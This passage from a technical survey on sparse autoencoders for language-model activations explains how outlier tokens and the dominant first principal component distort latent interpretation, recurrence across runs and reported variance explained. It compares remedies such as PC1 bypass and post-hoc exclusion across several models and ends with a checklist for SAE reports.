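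The experiment is only indirect evidence about position, because it removed all the dense directions together. Layer 25 is also close to the output, where many dense latents relate to the next token's first letter or to the model's uncertainty. The regressions that predict position almost perfectly from GPT-2's activations are better evidence, as is the smooth position curve that persists in random text.

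Even if the position signal is real, individual position latents may not be meaningful units. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may together span the right subspace while each one mixes several of the model's own features. A genuine position latent is still a confound if a researcher gives it a semantic label.

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that mark nouns, verbs, pronouns and other parts of speech in layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. For each category, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's latents and kept those with the highest weights, adding more until at least one was active on 95% of the category's tokens. This left 498 of about 131,000 latents.

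The team tested these latents on short sentences such as "I see the dog". The expected latents were nearly always active (average recall 94%), but so were many others (average precision 19%). Some of the unexpected activity came from first-token latents. Most sentences start with "I", so a first-token latent could easily be mistaken for a pronoun latent. When the team put a prefix with a different part of speech in front of each sentence, all of these activations moved to the prefix.

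First-token latents explain only part of the low precision, because the groups for different parts of speech also overlapped on ordinary text. The study's control task gave each word a random label, so it couldn't have revealed the position effect. Adding a prefix is easy, and researchers can do it for any latent before naming it.

### Important latents that don't recur

Outlier tokens cause a less obvious problem, which Delisle and Tan found by training SAEs repeatedly. SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as recurring if its cosine similarity with some latent in the other run was at least 0.7. They also ranked the latents by importance, measured by how much the language model's loss increased when they set a latent to zero in the SAE's reconstruction.

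In GPT-2, the latents that mattered most to the model recurred less often than others. About 47% of all latents had a match in another run, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important did. The figure for the top 50 was between 4% and 6% in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 holds less of the variance, it was 87% and 92%.

The explanation is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in infinitely many ways. Suppose an activation is $a\,v$, where $v$ is the PC1 direction and has length 1. A single latent along $v$ could rebuild it. So could two latents that lean away from $v$ on opposite sides:

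$$d_+ = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$$

Here $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both latents have the strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v$:

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-) = a\,v$$

TopK, the training method used here, limits the number of active latents but not their strength, so it doesn't favor one solution over another. If $\theta$ is 80° and another run uses a $u$ perpendicular to the first run's, latents from the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.03. Neither run's latents would count as recurring, although both SAEs reconstruct PC1 perfectly.

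This also explains why the latents look so important. With $a = 3{,}000$, each latent has a strength of about 8,640. Setting one to zero removes half of the PC1 component and leaves an error of about 8,510 along $u$, a direction absent from the original activation. Setting both to zero would leave a smaller error of 3,000.

Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. Each dictionary has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in regular use, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recur. Latents nearly at right angles to PC1 recur at the normal rate. The few latents that point almost along PC1 recur in every run, but half of the ten dictionaries have none. Gemma-2-2B has two such latents, which fits Sun, Stolfo and colleagues' finding that a pair of opposite latents rebuilds most of PC1 in that model.

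To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the component of each top-50 latent orthogonal to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this removal still caused 88% to 100% of the original increase in loss, so broken cancellation accounts for most of that increase. The problem also disappears where PC1 is weak. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 latents recur.

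In GPT-2, the low recurrence comes largely from the first token. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the loss used for the ranking, recurrence in the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. They tested this only in GPT-2. Leaving out the first position would probably help less in Qwen, which has many outliers at later positions.

The result also depends on how researchers measure importance. Delisle and Tan replaced each of a latent's active values with another of its active values instead of setting the latent to zero. This raised recurrence to 83% in GPT-2, but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Zeroing therefore accounts for much of the problem in GPT-2, probably because a tile has nearly the same value on every first token, so swapping values changes little.

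### What variance explained hides

Outliers also inflate an SAE's reconstruction score. The error along PC1 is at right angles to the rest of the error, so the total FVU is a weighted average of the two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}$$

The weight $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, PC1 accounts for less than 0.3% of the total error, so its term can be dropped. This gives the approximation used earlier, in which content FVU is total FVU divided by $1-w_1$.

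For Qwen-2.5-7B, the total FVU is 0.00037 and $w_1$ is 0.99888, so the content FVU is about 0.33. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses about 33% of the variance outside PC1. When PC1 is this dominant, it is better to compute content FVU directly, because rounding $w_1$ to 99.9% would change the formula's result to 0.37. The formula also fails for an SAE that reconstructs PC1 poorly, such as one trained without outliers but tested on all tokens.

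The last column gives the error for SAEs trained with PC1 bypass, one of the remedies described below.

| Model | Total variance explained | Content variance missed | Missed with PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.1% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.3% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
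| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The standard SAE for Qwen ranks first of the six by total variance explained but last by content variance explained. The one for Gemma-2-9B ranks last by total variance but ahead of three others by content variance. Qwen's SAE still does better than PCA on content variance. On a separate set of activations, it missed 32%, while PCA missed 47% using the best 64 components for each token.

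The same gap appears in DINOv2, a vision transformer, where an SAE explained 98.7% of the variance but missed 34% of the content. Another version of the model has registers, which are extra tokens that take over the role of the outliers. In that version, PC1's share of the variance fell from 96% to 4%, and the scores for variance and content nearly matched.

Content FVU removes only one direction, so outlier tokens can still affect it. In Qwen, the 1.9% of activations with the largest norms contribute about a quarter of the content error. Gradual changes with position also remain in both the error and the variance.

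Averages also hide differences between positions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that SAEs reconstruct later tokens less accurately and that their relative error on the first token is extremely low. But when the SAE's output replaced the model's activations, predictions at the first position worsened the most in layers where that token's activation has a very large norm. This fits the view that the large component mainly serves attention at later tokens. The information needed to predict from the first token would then be a small remainder, which an SAE can lose with little effect on its reconstruction error.

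### Three remedies

PC1 bypass takes PC1 out of the SAE's input. For an activation $x$ with mean $\mu$, the SAE receives

$$x_\perp = (x-\mu) - \big(v^{\top}(x-\mu)\big)\,v$$

and the researcher adds $\mu$ and the removed component to its output. The language model still gets the outliers that it needs, while the SAE's latents are free for everything else. In a standard SAE for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents on an outlier token are partly aligned with PC1.

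Post-hoc exclusion works with an existing SAE. The researcher drops a latent from the importance ranking if its squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents in regular use and leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

The table gives the share of latents that recur.

| Model | All latents | Top 50, standard | Top 50, PC1 bypass | Top 50, post-hoc exclusion |
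|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

Post-hoc exclusion does about as well as retraining for choosing which latents to study. Removing PC1 alone also seems enough. In Pythia-160M, recurrence in the top 50 rose from 4% to 86% when Delisle and Tan removed one component, and stayed between 74% and 90% as they removed up to 50 components.

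A magnitude penalty adds $\beta$ times the sum of the latents' strengths to the training loss. In the example with $a = 3{,}000$, the two tiles have a combined strength of about 17,300, while a single latent along PC1 needs only 3,000. The penalty therefore favours latents that point along PC1. In GPT-2, setting $\beta$ to 0.3 raised recurrence in the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in the number of active latents or the content error.

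But most of those top latents still help to rebuild PC1. The number of latents partly aligned with it rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they made up 73% of the top 50. A latent with high recurrence therefore doesn't necessarily represent content. The penalty can also be hard to tune. In another GPT-2 experiment, which limited the size of the gradients during training, the same $\beta$ left almost no latents active, and the SAE explained none of the content variance.

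Older SAEs already use a penalty of this kind, the $\ell_1$ penalty, instead of limiting the number of active latents. Between 95% and 100% of their top 50 latents recurred in every model that Delisle and Tan tested. However, the penalty shrinks all the latents' activations and worsens reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

Delisle and Tan also tried starting one latent along PC1. In GPT-2 this reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised recurrence in the top 50 to 68%, but the content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165.

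Crosscoders, a type of SAE that reconstructs two related sets of activations at once, have the same problem. In four tests on Pythia-1.4B, including one that paired two layers and one that paired two stages of training, bypassing PC1 raised recurrence in the top 50 from 3–4% to 83–93%.

### What PC1 bypass improves

Bypass improves reconstruction substantially only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it lowers the content error by 34%, compared with 1% to 5% in the other models. About two thirds of the gain in Qwen comes from the outlier tokens. In a separate test on ordinary tokens, the content FVU fell by about 15%, from 0.278 to 0.236. Bypass also uses one extra number per token for PC1. With one fewer active latent to offset this, SAEs kept 99% of the gain in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models.

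The language model's loss shows a similar pattern. Inserting the standard SAE's output into Qwen raised the loss by 0.115, while the bypass version raised it by 0.065, which is 44% less. In the other models, the bypass version's increase was 1% to 11% smaller than the standard SAE's.

Bypass has little effect on the dictionary as a whole. Between 44% and 68% of all latents recur with bypass, about the same range as without it. Bypass also doesn't remove position, because most position information lies outside PC1. A bypass SAE can therefore still learn early, late and sentence-position latents.

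To test whether the important latents became easier to interpret, Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each latent from examples. A second model then used the description to predict where the latent would be active in new texts. They used Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small, and swapped the models' roles. The table gives the average AUROC for the 100 most important latents.

| Model | Standard, Qwen describing | Bypass, Qwen describing | Standard, Mistral describing | Bypass, Mistral describing |
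|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.727 | 0.665 | 0.715 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 | 0.732 | 0.669 | 0.743 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 | 0.722 | 0.586 | 0.699 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 | 0.742 | 0.831 | 0.733 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.789 | 0.751 |

Scores fell in Llama and Gemma-2-2B, although the fall in Gemma is barely larger than the uncertainty. Llama's tiles may have raised its standard score, in which case the high score reflects position rather than meaning. The tiles are active almost only on the BOS token, so a description such as "the start of the text" makes their activity easy to predict.

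Some of the gains also depend on which inactive tokens the test uses. The table compares active tokens with random inactive ones. A harder test took the inactive tokens from places where a similar latent was active. In that test, when Mistral wrote the descriptions, the scores for GPT-2 and Qwen fell slightly under bypass instead of rising.

Bypass made almost no difference to sparse probing, in which a classifier uses only a few latents. Delisle and Tan chose 20 latents for each of four text classification tasks, including sentiment and news topic. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, and changes in individual results ranged from -2.4 to +3.1 points. This is unsurprising because probing selects latents that help predict the label, and tiles rarely do.

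The ranking matters more when researchers edit the model's behaviour. In one test, they could change five of the top 50 latents so that the model switched between "is" and "are" to match a new subject. A control edit, based on changing a different noun, had to leave the verb unchanged.

| Model | Standard | Post-hoc exclusion | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
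| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The corrected rankings contain some useful latents where the original ones had none, but success rates are still low in GPT-2 and Qwen. On a second task, identifying who receives an object, neither remedy succeeded more than about 12% of the time in any model.

### Released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also calculated the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for released dictionaries. A ratio of 1 means that the reported score is accurate for content, and a ratio of 2 means that the content error is twice as high as reported.

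| Dictionaries | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02 to 1.05 |

Qwen Scope's training excluded activations with extremely large norms. Leaving them out of the ratio as well lowers it to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers. A median across layers can hide a poor result in one layer, such as Gemma Scope's ratio of 1.56 in the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B.

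The ratio for OpenAI's SAEs depends on how the activations are scaled. It is 1.03 when they are rescaled to unit length, as in training, but 10.9 for the same SAE on the original scale. Scores computed before and after rescaling therefore aren't comparable.

Text length also affects the reported score. The same Pythia-160M SAE explains 97.6% of the variance on 128-token texts and 88.1% on 2,049-token texts. The score drops because PC1 accounts for a smaller share of the variance in longer texts. The SAE reconstructs content slightly better on the longer texts, with content FVU falling from 0.194 to 0.178.

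### Long activations and unused latents

Large activations also affect the score that an SAE uses to decide which latents are active, which is the subject of *Size Doesn't Matter* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). This score is normally the inner product of the activation and the latent's input direction. If that direction has length 1, the score equals the activation's length times its cosine similarity with the direction. A token whose activation has length 3,000 and similarity 0.05 therefore scores 150, while an ordinary token with length 100 and similarity 0.9 scores only 90.

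Activations with large norms cause problems in BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the highest latent scores across a whole batch of tokens. A large norm raises an activation's scores, so the SAE can keep many latents that barely match that activation, leaving fewer for ordinary tokens. The language model's next block normalizes its input, so it doesn't use the norm that raised those scores.

The proposed encoder uses a learned blend of cosine similarity and length. Training could have returned to the ordinary inner product but never did, and no latent came to depend on length by more than half. At the same reconstruction error, the new latents matched human-recognizable concepts far more often. Reweighting the loss barely helped, so the improvement seems to come from the encoder's score. The advantage didn't hold for every task or layer.

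Plain TopK is less affected by this problem because it selects a fixed number of latents for each token. That may be why rescaling to unit length changed the reconstruction scores so little in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces dead latents, those that never activate, to a few coordinates that, unlike massive activations, are large on all inputs. In many networks, especially those for biology and vision, 50% to 95% of latents are dead.

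A rough calculation shows how a large average activation could disable a latent. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, their average has length 1,000, and each activation differs from it by about 50. A random unit-length latent direction typically has an inner product of about 16 in magnitude with the average, but only about 0.8 with the rest of the activation. The average therefore almost always determines the sign of the latent's inner product with the full activation. A latent whose inner product with the average starts out negative stays off for nearly every input, so training has little chance to correct it.

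Subtracting the average activation before training eliminated unused latents in every model the paper tested. Across hundreds of layers, a measure of the bias computed before training also predicted how many latents would go unused. But subtraction doesn't solve the problem of outlier tokens. Delisle and Tan subtracted the average in all their SAEs, but in Qwen-2.5-7B only 5,098 of the 14,336 latents were active on at least about one token in a thousand, compared with 7,638 when they also used PC1 bypass.

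### What an SAE report should contain

The evaluation should use the same layer, BOS setting, text length, exclusions and scaling as the planned analysis, and the report should state all of them. It should also give these numbers:

- PC1's share of the variance, with and without outlier tokens
- total FVU and content FVU on the same tokens, with separate figures for ordinary tokens
- reconstruction error by position, at least for the first token and for early, middle and late ranges
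- the increase in the model's loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation, with the first position shown separately
- the number of active latents on ordinary and outlier tokens, and the share of latents that are never active
- the share of latents that recur in a second training run, for both the whole dictionary and the most important latents, with the similarity cutoff and the measure of importance
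- the number of important latents that are partly aligned with PC1
- the number of latents that track distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence
- for each latent with a semantic name, how well position alone predicts its activity, and whether it stays on the same word after the addition of a prefix.
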